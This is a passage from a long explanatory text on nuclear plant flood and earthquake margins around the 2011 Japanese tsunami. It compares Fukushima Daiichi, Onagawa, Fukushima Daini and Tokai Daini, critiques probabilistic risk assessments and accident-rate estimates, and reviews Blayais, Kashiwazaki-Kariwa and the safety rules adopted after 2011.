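Now suppose that once in 1,000 years an earthquake cuts the grid and sends a flood that disables both generators. The yearly frequency of losing all power is approximately

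f = g × p<sup>n</sup> + h

where g is the frequency of ordinary grid failures, p the chance that one generator fails, n the number of generators, and h the frequency of the flood. With g = 1/10, p = 1/100, n = 2 and h = 1/1,000, the plant loses all power about once in 990 years, roughly a hundred times as often as the first calculation suggested.

A third generator in the same basement would cut the first term a hundredfold but leave the second unchanged, so the plant would still lose all power about once in 1,000 years. Adding more generators or making them more reliable cannot make a total loss of power rarer than the flood that disables them all.

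Moving one of the two generators uphill helps much more. A flood then cuts all power only if the upper generator also fails, which happens in one flood out of 100, or once in 100,000 years. Ordinary double failures also happen once in 100,000 years, so the plant loses all power once in 50,000 years, about one-fiftieth as often as before. This assumes that the two generators share no equipment the flood can reach, such as switchgear in the basement.

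The earthquake was also a common cause of failure, because it both cut off grid power and raised the tsunami that disabled the backup generators. A calculation that treats grid failure and flooding as independent and multiplies their frequencies would make such an accident look extremely rare.

### The cliff edge

The safety systems withstood shaking that exceeded the design values by up to 25 per cent in a few places, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan*. A pipe support can usually carry more than its design load, because the material is stronger than the calculation assumes and can bend before it breaks.

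An electrical panel works normally while floodwater is just below it and fails when the water reaches it. Water coming through a single doorway may also reach many panels. TEPCO found no damage to the outer walls and pillars of the main buildings at Fukushima Daiichi. The water came in through doors, shutters, air intakes, hatches and cable openings, then ran along corridors and down stairwells into the basements, where most of the generators and switchgear stood.

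A flood that peaked at 9.9 metres would have stayed just below the ground around Units 1 to 4. One that peaked at 10.5 metres, 6 per cent higher, could have poured into basements several metres below that ground. Engineers call such a point a cliff edge, because a small increase in the hazard produces a large increase in damage. The plant had another cliff edge at the seawater pumps, which stood on the 4-metre ground. A wave that stopped the pumps but did not reach the buildings would have disabled the ten water-cooled generators and left the air-cooled generators, switchgear and batteries working. The operators would have faced a serious emergency, but they would still have had lights, instruments and some power.

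After the accident, Japan's regulator ordered the operator of every nuclear plant to calculate the plant's cliff edges, the levels of shaking and flooding beyond which it would suffer serious damage. Ibaraki Prefecture's *県内の原子力施設の被災状況とその後の対策*, a record of damage to the prefecture's nuclear sites and the measures that followed, gives the results for Tokai Daini. The operator calculated that, with the emergency measures added since 2011, the plant could withstand a 15.0-metre tsunami and shaking 1.73 times as strong as the design earthquake. Unlike a simple pass against the design basis, these figures measure how far the plant is from serious damage, but they do not indicate how often a larger tsunami might occur.

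### Onagawa

The wave at Onagawa was as high as the one at Fukushima Daiichi, but the plant's main buildings stood on ground almost 5 metres higher. AIChE's *Profits over Safety Culture at Fukushima, Explains Report* (2015) retells a popular newspaper account that credits Hirai, a retired vice-president of Tohoku Electric who joined the planning committee in 1968. As a boy he had visited a shrine that the tsunami of 869 had destroyed, and he is said to have fought "a one-man war" for a high site and sea wall.

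*Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant* (Sasagawa and Hirata, 2012), by two of the company's engineers, describes a more collective decision. By their account, the company had compared possible ground levels and already favoured about 15 metres when it asked a committee of nine experts, in civil engineering, geophysics and other fields, whether this was safe against tsunamis. The committee pointed out that an earthquake further south, like those of 869 and 1611, might cause a higher tsunami at Onagawa than the better-known ones of 1896 and 1933. It concluded that about 15 metres was enough.

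The two accounts are compatible, since Hirai may have argued for the height inside the company or the committee. But Sasagawa and Hirata name only the committee's chairman, Masashi Honma. They also do not explain what else the company considered when it compared ground levels, so fear of tsunamis may not have been the only reason for the height.

The Onagawa plant's margin shrank with almost every new tsunami estimate. The ground was at 14.8 metres, almost 12 metres above the original estimate of about 3 metres. In the 1980s the company searched the Sendai plain for traces of the 869 tsunami and judged that the 1611 tsunami had been larger at Onagawa. A computer simulation of the 1611 tsunami gave 9.1 metres, which reduced the margin to 5.7 metres. The civil engineers' 2002 method gave 13.6 metres, which reduced it to 1.2 metres. The 2011 earthquake lowered the ground to about 13.8 metres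 before the tsunami arrived. The sea then rose to 13 metres, about 80 centimetres below the level of the buildings.

The 2002 estimate for Onagawa was close to the real wave height, even though it assumed much smaller earthquakes than the one that occurred. The same method gave less than half the real height at Fukushima Daiichi, so an engineer who checked it only against Onagawa would have wrongly thought it sound.

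Water still rose through a seawater channel into the basement of Unit 2's reactor building and flooded cooling pumps, which stopped two of the plant's five running generators. The other three kept running, and one of five grid lines had survived the earthquake. The designers had also prepared for the sea to draw back. It fell below the cooling-water intakes for several minutes, but the intake channels held enough water for about 40 minutes of pumping.

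### Fukushima Daini

The tsunami also exceeded TEPCO's estimate at Fukushima Daini, where the 2002 method had given 5.2 metres and the sea reached about 9. The main buildings stood on ground at 12 metres, above the height of the wave at the shore, but part of that ground still flooded because water rushed up a road at the southern end of the site. According to TEPCO, the water reached 12 to 14.5 metres there, and 15 to 16 metres in a few places.

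Nine of the twelve generators became unusable, some because they flooded and others because they lost equipment they needed. In the cooling-pump buildings, the flood disabled all but one of the emergency power panels, so only Unit 3 could still remove heat to the sea. The plant was close to the same kind of failure as its neighbour, but one of its four grid lines still worked. Another had been out for maintenance, and the earthquake had cut the other two.

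With that power line and the batteries, the control rooms kept their instruments, and steam-driven pumps put water into the reactors. Workers replaced damaged pump motors and laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable to power them. Within about 36 hours of the tsunami, they had done enough to restore cooling. The National Research Council considers that the outcome could have been far worse if the last line had failed. Skilled repairs saved the plant, but they depended on the crew being able to see what needed repair and having power to send through the cable.

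The tsunami was lower at Fukushima Daini than at Fukushima Daiichi, 12 kilometres away, largely by luck. In TEPCO's simulation, six parts of the fault that had slipped a long way each sent waves of similar size towards both plants, and the sea floor near the coast amplified them about equally. Most of the peaks reached Daiichi together and added up, but they reached Daini at different times. The tsunami damaged the gauges at both plants, so this explanation relies on the model, which reproduced the flooding well.

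### Tokai Daini

Tokai Daini's margin was even smaller than Onagawa's, and much more recent. When the Japan Atomic Power Company applied for the plant's licence in 1971, it based the height of the pumps on the highest tide at a nearby port, 1.46 metres, and placed them at 3.31 metres, according to its history of the plant's defences, *津波の評価及び耐津波設計* (2016). In 1997, while government ministries were reviewing tsunami defences, the company simulated the tsunami of 1677, obtained a height of 4.41 metres, and raised the walls around the pumps to 4.91 metres.

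In 2002 the civil engineers' method gave a tsunami height of 4.86 metres. The walls were 5 centimetres higher, and the company confirmed that the pumps were safe. In October 2007, Ibaraki Prefecture published a map of possible tsunami flooding. The company recalculated the height in 2008 using the prefecture's assumptions and got 5.72 metres. It decided to add a wall of 6.11 metres, which it finished in September 2010.

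Six months later the sea rose to about 5.4 metres, above the old walls but below the new one. The company had not yet sealed all the openings around the northern pump pit. Water ran in through a drain and a cable duct and submerged the motor of one pump, so the generator it cooled had to stop. The pumps in the southern pit, where the sealing was complete, stayed dry. The plant had lost grid power and did not regain it until the evening of 13 March, but its other two generators kept the reactor cool.

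With only the old walls, the sea would probably have reached the pumps for all three generators. A meltdown would not necessarily have followed, because Ibaraki Prefecture lists other ways to put water into the reactor, including a diesel-driven fire pump. But the plant would have entered an emergency like the one at Fukushima Daiichi without its most important source of power.

The prefecture's work on tsunamis implied a lower wave at Fukushima Daiichi than TEPCO had already estimated, so it gave the company no such reason to build.

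### Judgement, luck and thin margins

Many writers have concluded that better judgement saved Onagawa. Ryu and Meshkati (2014), in *Why You Haven't Heard About Onagawa Nuclear Power Station*, call the companies' different safety cultures the root cause of the two plants' different fates. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) points out that Tohoku Electric built its plant at almost five times the tsunami height it first estimated, while TEPCO lowered its site, partly to save money on construction.

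Onagawa's high site protected it against errors in every later tsunami estimate, including errors that nobody had yet discovered. The plant would have flooded if its main buildings had stood at 10 metres. The National Research Council attributes the plant's survival to good design for earthquakes and tsunamis, citing the pump pits and the five grid lines as well as the elevation.

However, safety culture does not explain why Fukushima Daini fared better than Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO ran both plants, used the same method to estimate the tsunami height at each, and underestimated it at both. Daini had higher ground, a lower wave and a grid line that kept working. TEPCO did show judgement in making parts of Daini's buildings watertight after the 2002 estimate, but the flood still disabled most of the generators there.

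Onagawa's success also depended on the wave being no higher than it was. According to TEPCO's simulation, the timing of the peaks alone made a difference of about 4 metres between two sites 12 kilometres apart. That is five times Onagawa's remaining margin. Fukushima Daiichi might still have flooded at Onagawa's elevation, because the water reached 15.5 metres around Units 1 to 4. Comparing the two heights can't settle the question, because a higher site would have changed how the water ran up the shore, but any flood would have been much shallower.

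At Tokai Daini, acting on the prefecture's map led the company to build a wall 1.2 metres higher than the old ones, which made a difference only for waves between those two heights. By chance, the 2011 tsunami fell within that range and came after the wall was finished. Three years earlier, the same good decision would not yet have led to any construction. The company now designs for a tsunami of about 17 metres. In 2011, neither the wall nor the 8-metre ground behind it would have kept out a wave of that height.

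## The accident probabilities calculated before 2011

In November 2010, four months before the tsunami, TEPCO issued its ten-yearly safety review of Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, which would be the first of the plant's three reactors to melt down. The review gave Unit 1 a core damage frequency of 3.9 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per year, or one accident in about 26 million years.

The IAEA lists the corresponding figures for Units 1 to 4. The last column gives the share of each total that came from losing all alternating-current power, as the plant did in 2011.

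| Unit | Date of review | Core damage frequency per year | One accident in | Share from loss of alternating current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2010 | 3.9 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 26 million years | 6% |
| 2 | June 2001 | 9.9 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 10 million years | 44% |
| 3 | March 2006 | 1.3 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 8 million years | 16% |
| 4 | March 2008 | 1.6 × 10<sup>-7</sup> | 6 million years | 25% |

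### What the figures covered

None of these figures accounted for tsunamis. The analysts counted only internal events, such as pump failures or operator mistakes, with the reactor running or shut down. They left out earthquakes, fires, floods from any source, accidents in used-fuel pools, and accidents at more than one reactor at a time.

The analysts did include the loss of power, but in a mild form. They assumed a 95 per cent chance that grid power would return within 30 minutes, and they assumed that a reactor without power could draw some from a neighbouring one. Both assumptions are reasonable for an ordinary grid fault, but much less so after an earthquake that brings down transmission lines and a flood that reaches the neighbouring reactor too. The analysts also estimated that operators would fail only about once in 500 attempts to vent the containment, the vessel around the reactor,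 when its pressure rose too high. The IAEA objects that the plant had no procedure for doing this without power, compressed air or light.

TEPCO was following the rules when it left so much out. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission decided in 1992 that the risk from the country's reactors was already low, and encouraged operators to reduce it further through voluntary measures. The commission's guidance called for a PRA of internal events only. Operators used such PRAs to check the measures, and for reactors of Unit 1's type the calculated core damage frequency fell from 4.3 × 10<sup>-7</sup> to 2.8 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per year. In the IAEA's view, results like this added to the industry's confidence that its plants were safe. In 2006 the regulator told operators to assess earthquakes as well, but TEPCO had not finished that work for Fukushima Daiichi by 2011.

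The figures covered only internal events, so an accident caused by a tsunami did not strictly contradict them. But there were other reasons to doubt them. The IAEA points out that they were at least 100 times lower than the worldwide average for similar reactors, and that nobody investigated why.

The plant had also had its own warning in 1991, when a corroded pipe in Unit 1's turbine building leaked sea water at 20 cubic metres an hour and flooded an emergency generator's room. The IAEA judges from this incident that floods would disable the generators, batteries and switchgear at least once in 1,000 reactor-years, and would then probably damage the core. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.) The agency does not show how it reached that number, and the leak disabled much less equipment than the agency's predicted floods would, so the number may be too high. Even if it were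 100 times too high, floods from inside the building would have made core damage about 250 times as frequent as the review of Unit 1 reported.

### The probabilistic tsunami study of 2006

By then, TEPCO's own analysts were developing a way to calculate how often large tsunamis would strike. In 2006, they and colleagues from Tokyo Electric Power Services presented *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan*. They accepted that a tsunami might exceed the design height, because so much about tsunamis is uncertain. To estimate how often this would happen, they used a logic tree, which combines the results of rival earthquake models.

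The analysts start with one set of assumptions about where earthquakes occur, how large they are and how often they happen. They simulate the tsunami from each earthquake and allow for some scatter around the calculated height, since no simulation is exact. The exceedance frequency for a height *h* is then

ν(h) = Σ ν<sub>i</sub> × P(H > h | earthquake i)

where ν<sub>i</sub> is the yearly frequency of earthquake *i* and the second factor is the chance that its wave, of height *H*, exceeds *h* at the site. Doing this for every height gives a hazard curve, which shows how often the sea should rise above each level.

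Seismologists disagree about the assumptions, so each disagreement becomes a fork in the tree. At one fork, for example, the question might be whether a great tsunami earthquake can occur off Fukushima at all. Each answer gets a weight, often from a poll of experts, and the weights at a fork add up to 1. Multiplying the weights along a path through the tree gives the weight *w*<sub>k</sub> of one complete model, and the mean hazard curve is the weighted average of the curves from all the models:

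mean ν(h) = Σ w<sub>k</sub> × ν<sub>k</sub>(h)

The weights, unlike the frequencies, measure the experts' confidence. The trench off Fukushima either can or cannot produce such an earthquake, and a weight of 10 per cent means that the experts are 10 per cent confident that it can.

An invented example shows how much the calculated probabilities depend on whether a model includes great tsunami earthquakes off Fukushima. In a model without them, the sea exceeds 6 metres at the plant once in 10,000 years and 10 metres once in a million years. In a model that includes them, the sea exceeds 6 metres once in 500 years and 10 metres once in 2,000 years.

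| Weight on the second model | Sea above 6 metres | Sea above 10 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |
| 1% | Once in 8,400 years | Once in 167,000 years |
| 10% | Once in 3,400 years | Once in 20,000 years |
| 50% | Once in 950 years | Once in 4,000 years |

Giving the second model a weight of 10 per cent rather than zero roughly triples the calculated frequency of a 6-metre sea, but multiplies that of a 10-metre sea by about 50. At 10 metres the first model contributes almost nothing, so the combined frequency is roughly the second model's frequency multiplied by its weight. Claiming that the sea exceeds 10 metres less than once in 100,000 years therefore requires being more than 98 per cent sure that the second model is wrong. It is hard to see how anyone could have been that sure, since the government's earthquake headquarters had endorsed something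 like the second model in 2002.

The result also depends on which average the analysts report. Half the weight lies above the median curve and half below. In the example, the median would follow the first model until the second had half the weight, so a minority opinion would not affect it, even if that opinion accounted for nearly all the danger.

In 2006, TEPCO estimated that the chance of a tsunami higher than 6 metres on the Fukushima coast in the next 50 years was less than 1 in 100, or on average less than once in 5,000 years. The IAEA cites this estimate from a report by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body. The total core damage frequency that TEPCO reported for Unit 1 in 2010 was about 5,000 times smaller than this upper limit on the tsunami frequency. A 6-metre wave would not by itself have reached the reactor buildings. But if the true tsunami frequency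 was close to the limit, and only one such wave in 1,000 led to a meltdown, the core damage frequency from tsunamis alone would have been five times TEPCO's reported total.

TEPCO attributed the omission to large uncertainties about tsunamis and the lack of an established method for including them in a PRA. The IAEA does not accept this explanation, because analysts routinely report uncertainties and test how much their results depend on them. Large uncertainty is also a poor reason to leave a hazard out, because omitting it has the same effect on the total as giving it a frequency of zero.

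### What the record of accidents implies

After 2011, several researchers estimated the frequency of accidents by counting past ones instead of using fault trees. They needed the number of accidents and the number of reactor-years of operation, but had trouble agreeing on how many accidents had happened. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) reports that the IAEA keeps no comprehensive historical record of core damage accidents.

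*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counted four core melts in power reactors: Dumfries in Scotland (1967), Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima. It counted Fukushima once because a single cause had destroyed all three reactors. Raju counted Fukushima three times, left out Dumfries, and added two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used a broader list that included partial meltdowns.

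| Study | Accidents | Reactor-years | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Raju, Fukushima counted once | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 |
| Raju, Fukushima counted three times | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 | about 14,500 | 1 in 1,450 |

With so few accidents, chance has a large effect on these averages. Rose and Sweeting treated core melts as rare, independent events, which follow the Poisson distribution, and calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548 reactor-years. The average result of the NRC's 1990 study of five American plants, about 1 in 11,000, is within that interval, and the 1975 Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 is slightly below it. The record suggests that the early American PRAs were too optimistic, but not by a factor of thousands.

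Raju tested much lower figures. The makers of two new reactor designs, the European EPR and the American AP1000, had calculated core damage frequencies of 7.08 × 10<sup>-7</sup> and 5.09 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per year, and officials in India had claimed 10<sup>-7</sup> for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. Raju first treated every possible accident rate as equally plausible, then used Bayes' theorem to update on the accidents that had occurred. If *n* accidents have happened in *T* reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is no higher than some very low value λ<sub>0</sub> is approximately

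(λ<sub>0</sub>T)<sup>n+1</sup> / (n + 1)!

At the EPR's calculated rate, the world's reactors should have had about 0.011 core damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years. They had eight. The formula gives a probability of about 5 × 10<sup>-24</sup> that the true rate is as low as the EPR's. Counting Fukushima's three meltdowns as one accident raises that probability only to 3 × 10<sup>-18</sup>.

None of those 15,247 reactor-years came from an EPR, so the average accident rate may not apply to it. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque criticise calculations with a constant rate for treating all the reactors of the past 50 years as identical. When they let the rate change with time, it fell by about 11 per cent a year and reached 3.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> in 2011, or 1 in 31,000 reactor-years. That is close to the American industry's estimate of about 1 in 50,000 from its PRAs. Most of the accidents happened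 when the industry was young, so the average over its whole history does not show the improvement.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque do not consider this trend conclusive. Most reactors run for decades, so the fleet changes little from year to year and the yearly counts are not independent. Using a model that allows for this dependence, they concluded that Fukushima had caused a tenfold increase in the estimated risk of a core melt somewhere in the world in the following year. With a constant rate, the increase was only 8 per cent.

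Raju answered the objection by assuming that safety had improved exponentially as the industry gained experience, by a factor of up to 50 since the first commercial reactors. Under that assumption, the probability that the current accident rate was as low as the EPR's figure rose to 3 × 10<sup>-16</sup>, or 10<sup>-11</sup> if Fukushima is counted as a single accident. Raju concluded that even newer reactors could not be as safe as their makers calculated.

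This goes too far. Raju's model limits improvement to a factor of at most 50, which allows the current rate to be only about 12 times lower than the historical average, whereas the EPR's figure is more than 700 times lower. The model therefore almost rules out the makers' claim before any accident data are considered. It also describes the industry as a whole, and it treats the late date of the Fukushima accident as evidence against recent progress, although the reactors that melted were 1960s designs. The calculation does show that gradual improvement across the industry cannot explain the gap, but the accident record is not yet enough to determine whether one new design is far safer than all earlier ones.

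Smaller accidents are more numerous and might show whether the industry learns, but the result depends on which list of accidents is used. Rose and Sweeting analysed 16 events compiled by *The Guardian* and found no learning after about the first 500 reactor-years. In a longer list by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, a reactor's yearly chance of an incident or accident fell from 0.01 in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010.

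Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) found in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* that accidents costing more than 20 million dollars had become less frequent per reactor since the 1970s. But they also estimated, as the University of Sussex reported, that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost 425 billion dollars, five times as much as all the other accidents combined. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, by the same researchers, puts the chance of another accident on the scale of Fukushima at 50 per cent every 60 to 150 years. A fall in the number of accidents therefore may not reduce the industry's expected losses much if it is mainly a fall in small ones.

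Allowing for the decline in accident rates from old to new reactors brings the observed rate close to the American PRA estimates, but that rate is still about 800 times TEPCO's figure for Unit 1. Part of the gap is due to scope, since the observed accidents had all kinds of causes and TEPCO's figure included only some of them.

### Whether the method failed or went unused

Critics such as the physicist M. V. Ramana, quoted in WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, and the sociologist John Downer do not trust the results of PRAs as absolute values. They argue that the list of ways a reactor can fail is never complete. Every missing sequence makes the total too low, and analysts can't estimate the size of an omission they are unaware of.

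Raju adds that the problem gets worse as a plant gets safer. Once engineers have found and fixed the obvious faults, most of the remaining risk comes from unlikely combinations of events, which are the hardest to foresee. A reactor is also exposed to extreme earthquakes and tsunamis, and estimates of how often these occur are crude. Raju cites a similar failure in aviation. Boeing estimated that the batteries of its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but this happened twice in the first 52,000 hours.

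Raju also suspects that the industry does not believe its own numbers. India's liability law capped compensation at about 25 billion rupees. If a reactor had one core damage accident in 10 million years, insuring it up to the cap should cost around 2,500 rupees a year, yet foreign suppliers refused to build in India without legal protection from liability. Their refusal is suggestive, but they may have feared that a future government would ignore the cap. Raju notes that the damage from an accident could be a thousand times larger than the cap.

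Many practitioners drew the opposite lesson from the accident, that the method would have worked if TEPCO had used all of it. Seven weeks after the tsunami, Epstein, a risk analyst at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, tried to show in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan Earthquake* (2011) what a simple calculation from historical records would have found. Epstein counted six earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more on the coast north of the plant since 869 and estimated that they occur about once in 205 years. One of the six, in 869, had brought a tsunami higher than 5.7 metres. Multiplying the earthquake frequency by 1/6 gave one such tsunami in about 1,230 years.

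Epstein then used only the past 400 years, in which no such tsunami had struck the Sendai coast, and got a frequency of about once in 25,500 years. The two results differ by a factor of 20. He settled on a frequency of about once in 2,000 years for core damage from a tsunami, which is five times the usual limit of once in 10,000 years.

Epstein reproduces an official table from January 2011 that gives each Japanese nuclear plant's chance of experiencing violent shaking, of intensity 6 or more on the Japanese scale, within 30 years. The chance was 84 per cent for Hamaoka, on another part of the coast, and 0.0 per cent for Fukushima Daiichi. Two months later, the intensity at Fukushima Daiichi was about 6.

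Epstein's calculation has a serious weakness, however. Geologists had inferred that the tsunami of 869 was about 8 metres high on the Sendai plain but only about 4 metres near the plant. Epstein used the higher value as a precaution and assumed that such a wave would flood the turbine buildings, which stood on ground at 10 metres. That would have happened only if the water had risen further as it came ashore. A proper assessment needed the frequency of floods above 10 metres, which cannot be worked out from six earthquakes. Epstein argues that even if a 14-metre flood were ten times rarer, which is a guess, it would still damage the core once in 20,000 years, far too often for an accident that releases radioactivity.

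The IAEA agrees with Epstein. It holds that even a basic PRA for tsunamis would have given a core damage frequency well above once in 10,000 years, because engineers already knew that flooding in the turbine buildings could cut off all power. Japan's nuclear safety research organisation had published a method that assumed equipment would fail once the water rose above it.

But TEPCO was not the only company to leave this out. Epstein notes that the PRAs for two Californian plants, Diablo Canyon and San Onofre, had no accident sequence for a tsunami that overtopped their defences. When he asked colleagues what PRAs in general had missed, they also mentioned strong aftershocks, emergencies lasting more than 24 hours, and damage to several reactors on one site. Because the method's most experienced users left the same gaps, it is hard to defend the method by saying that TEPCO used it badly.

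The two sides are partly answering different questions. At Fukushima Daiichi the path to the accident was short and easy to find, since seawater only had to reach electrical equipment in basements. An analyst who included floods would have found it whatever frequency they assigned, which supports Epstein. But nobody could have calculated the frequency reliably. Epstein's two estimates differed by a factor of 20, and using a logic tree would have shifted the disagreement to the choice of weights. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers has since acknowledged that its engineers and researchers could not estimate the scale of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

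Epstein would accept much of this. He warns against treating the mean as conclusive in a risk assessment, and says a PRA is valuable mainly for what analysts learn about the plant while doing the analysis. He also distrusts logic trees for tsunamis, because they can lead analysts to overlook extreme events. The sharper disagreement is over whether a regulator may compare the final number with a limit and call the plant safe enough.

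Accidents and near-accidents at plants that already have a full PRA would be the best evidence of whether Epstein's side is right that the method works when people use all of it. They would support that view if most followed sequences that the analysts had listed, at about the expected rates, and would support the critics if they kept starting in ways that nobody had listed. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) have gathered about 900 events in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, partly so that researchers can study such accident precursors.

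Operating experience can hardly confirm a very low estimate of core damage frequency, although it can refute one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the EPR's figure is not too low, operators would need about 4 million reactor-years without a core damage accident. Even if all the world's 440 or so reactors were EPRs, accumulating that much experience would take more than 9,000 years.

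## Other exceeded design limits and the rules adopted after 2011

Nuclear plants had faced conditions worse than their designers assumed before 2011. A storm flooded a French plant in 1999, and an earthquake in 2007 shook TEPCO's largest plant up to three and a half times as hard as its design allowed for. Neither event damaged a reactor core. Engineers responded mainly by correcting the estimates that had proved wrong. After 2011, regulators also began to require equipment for handling conditions worse than the estimates.

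### Blayais, 1999

The Blayais plant has four reactors on the Gironde estuary in south-west France, where more than 200 floods have been recorded since 585. In the 1970s its designers took 4.0 metres above the French reference level as a safe height. They built the plant on ground at 4.5 metres, with some equipment in basements, and surrounded it with a sea wall 5.2 metres high at the front and 4.75 metres high along the sides.

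The plant's 1998 safety review concluded that the wall should be 5.7 metres high. The operator, Électricité de France (EDF), planned the work for 2000 and then postponed it to 2002. On 29 November 1999 the regional authority wrote to ask why.

Four weeks later, on the evening of 27 December, a violent storm coincided with a rising tide. The water reached between 5.0 and 5.3 metres, came over the wall and washed away part of its rock facing. The storm also cut power lines. All four reactors lost one of their two grid supplies. Units 2 and 4 also lost the other, shut down, and relied on diesel generators until about 22:20. At Unit 1 the flood stopped two of the four pumps that supply cooling water to the safety systems. At Units 1 and 2 it disabled emergency pumps that inject water into the reactor and spray the containment. Workers had to remove about 90,000 cubic metres of water from the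 buildings over the following days.

The emergency organisation did little better. A high-water alarm sounded two and a half hours after the flooding began, and only in Unit 4's control room. The alarm should have prompted the operators to start the site's emergency plan, but their manual left out that instruction, and the plan did not start until nine the next morning.

France's nuclear safety institute estimated that if the remaining cooling pumps at Blayais had also failed, the operators would have had more than ten hours before the core began to melt. The generators kept working, unlike at Fukushima Daiichi.

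The main fault in the flood assessment was that it omitted the waves that wind raises on an estuary, which were not among the five causes of flooding listed in the French rule (river floods, dam failures, tides, storm surges and tsunamis). Evidence for these waves was easy to find. Accounts of a flood in 1875 blamed a high tide together with wind blowing along the estuary, and an official report on the 1981 flood warned against underestimating that combination.

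EDF's new method added eight more causes of flooding, including wind waves, heavy rain, rising groundwater and leaks from the plant's own tanks and pipes, and considered realistic combinations of causes. The safety institute proposed two tests for every French plant. Buildings with safety equipment should stand above the highest expected water level plus a margin, and operators should seal anything lower. Five other plants failed the first test. The improvements cost about 110 million euros. The walls at Blayais are now 8 metres high.

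Jean-Noël Salomon, a geographer in Bordeaux, argues that this is not enough, because the new method combines major events but not the most extreme ones. A critic could always ask for a worse combination, however high the wall is. Sealing the basements helps whatever the cause of the flood, even if no one has listed that cause.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2007

On 16 July 2007 a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck about 16 kilometres from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO's seven-reactor plant on the Sea of Japan. The table compares the peak east-west acceleration at the base of each reactor building with the design value. Horizontal shaking was strongest in that direction. Accelerations are in gal, where one gal is one centimetre per second squared and gravity is about 980 gal.

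| Unit | Design value (gal) | Observed (gal) | Observed ÷ design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 680 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 167 | 606 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 193 | 384 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 194 | 492 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 254 | 442 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 263 | 322 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 263 | 356 | 1.4 |

Three running reactors and a fourth that was starting up all shut down automatically, and IAEA inspectors later found no significant visible damage to safety equipment. Non-safety equipment was damaged more. A transformer at Unit 3 caught fire, slightly radioactive water from Unit 6 reached the sea, and a broken fire-fighting pipe let roughly 2,000 cubic metres of water into Unit 1's basement.

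The safety equipment survived because engineers add an allowance at almost every step of a structural design, and the allowances multiply. In a hypothetical example, the design code limits the calculated stress in a pipe support to two-thirds of the stress at which the steel begins to bend permanently. The steel is 20 per cent stronger than its specification, and the calculation overstates the load by 50 per cent. The support then begins to bend permanently at 2.7 times the design earthquake (1.5 × 1.2 × 1.5). Japanese rules added another allowance by also requiring the most important structures to withstand a steady sideways force three times that required for ordinary buildings.

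These allowances also cover an underestimated earthquake, although nobody chose them for that purpose. They would not help against an underestimated flood, because a 7-metre flood would still go over a 6-metre wall built from concrete twice as strong as specified.

Structural margin also has the drawback that nobody knows exactly how large it is until an earthquake uses some of it. TEPCO had to inspect and reanalyse the whole plant, and did not restart the first reactor until 2009. The company traced the underestimate to three effects. The fault had released about 1.5 times as much short-period shaking as expected for its size, the deep rock beneath the site roughly doubled it, and folded layers beneath Units 1 to 4 doubled it again. Together these make a factor of six. TEPCO later raised the design earthquake, measured at an idealised bedrock surface, from 450 gal to 2,300 gal for Units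 1 to 4 and 1,209 gal for Units 5 to 7.

After this earthquake, TEPCO gave Fukushima Daiichi fire-fighting equipment that included fire engines, and in 2011 workers used the engines to pump water into the overheating reactors. The engines arrived too late to save the fuel, but workers could use them in an accident nobody had planned them for because they did not depend on the plant's power supply or on any estimate of the tsunami.

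### Japan's new standards

In September 2012 Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), whose new standards took effect in July 2013. The standards apply to existing plants as well as new ones, so operators cannot restart an old reactor until it meets them.

Some of the standards revise the design limits. Each operator must work out a "standard tsunami" for its site that accounts for sources beyond those in the historical record, and must use walls and watertight doors to keep it out of important buildings. A fault counts as active if it may have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years, and no important building may stand on the outcrop of an active fault.

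The NRA also made measures compulsory for severe accidents that exceed the design limits. Operators must keep mobile generators and pumps away from the reactor buildings, so that one event is unlikely to disable both, and must be able to manage for seven days with the supplies on site. They must also build a separate facility, with its own control room, from which staff could cool a reactor after a deliberate aircraft crash. The NRA has enforced the deadline for this facility. Kyushu Electric missed it and shut down Unit 1 at its Sendai plant in March 2020 as a result.

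### The American rule and the dispute over it

In March 2012 the NRC ordered American operators to prepare for events beyond the design basis. The industry calls its response FLEX, for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". The planning starts from an assumed plant condition rather than from an earthquake or flood of a given size. The plant has lost all alternating-current power and normal access to the river, lake or sea that takes away its heat, and the operator must show how it would keep the reactor core, the containment and the used-fuel pool safe.

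The response has three phases. First, the crew relies on installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps. Then it connects portable pumps and generators stored on the site. The operator keeps at least one more set of these than it needs for all the reactors. Finally, heavier equipment arrives from one of two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, with a target delivery time of 24 hours or less.

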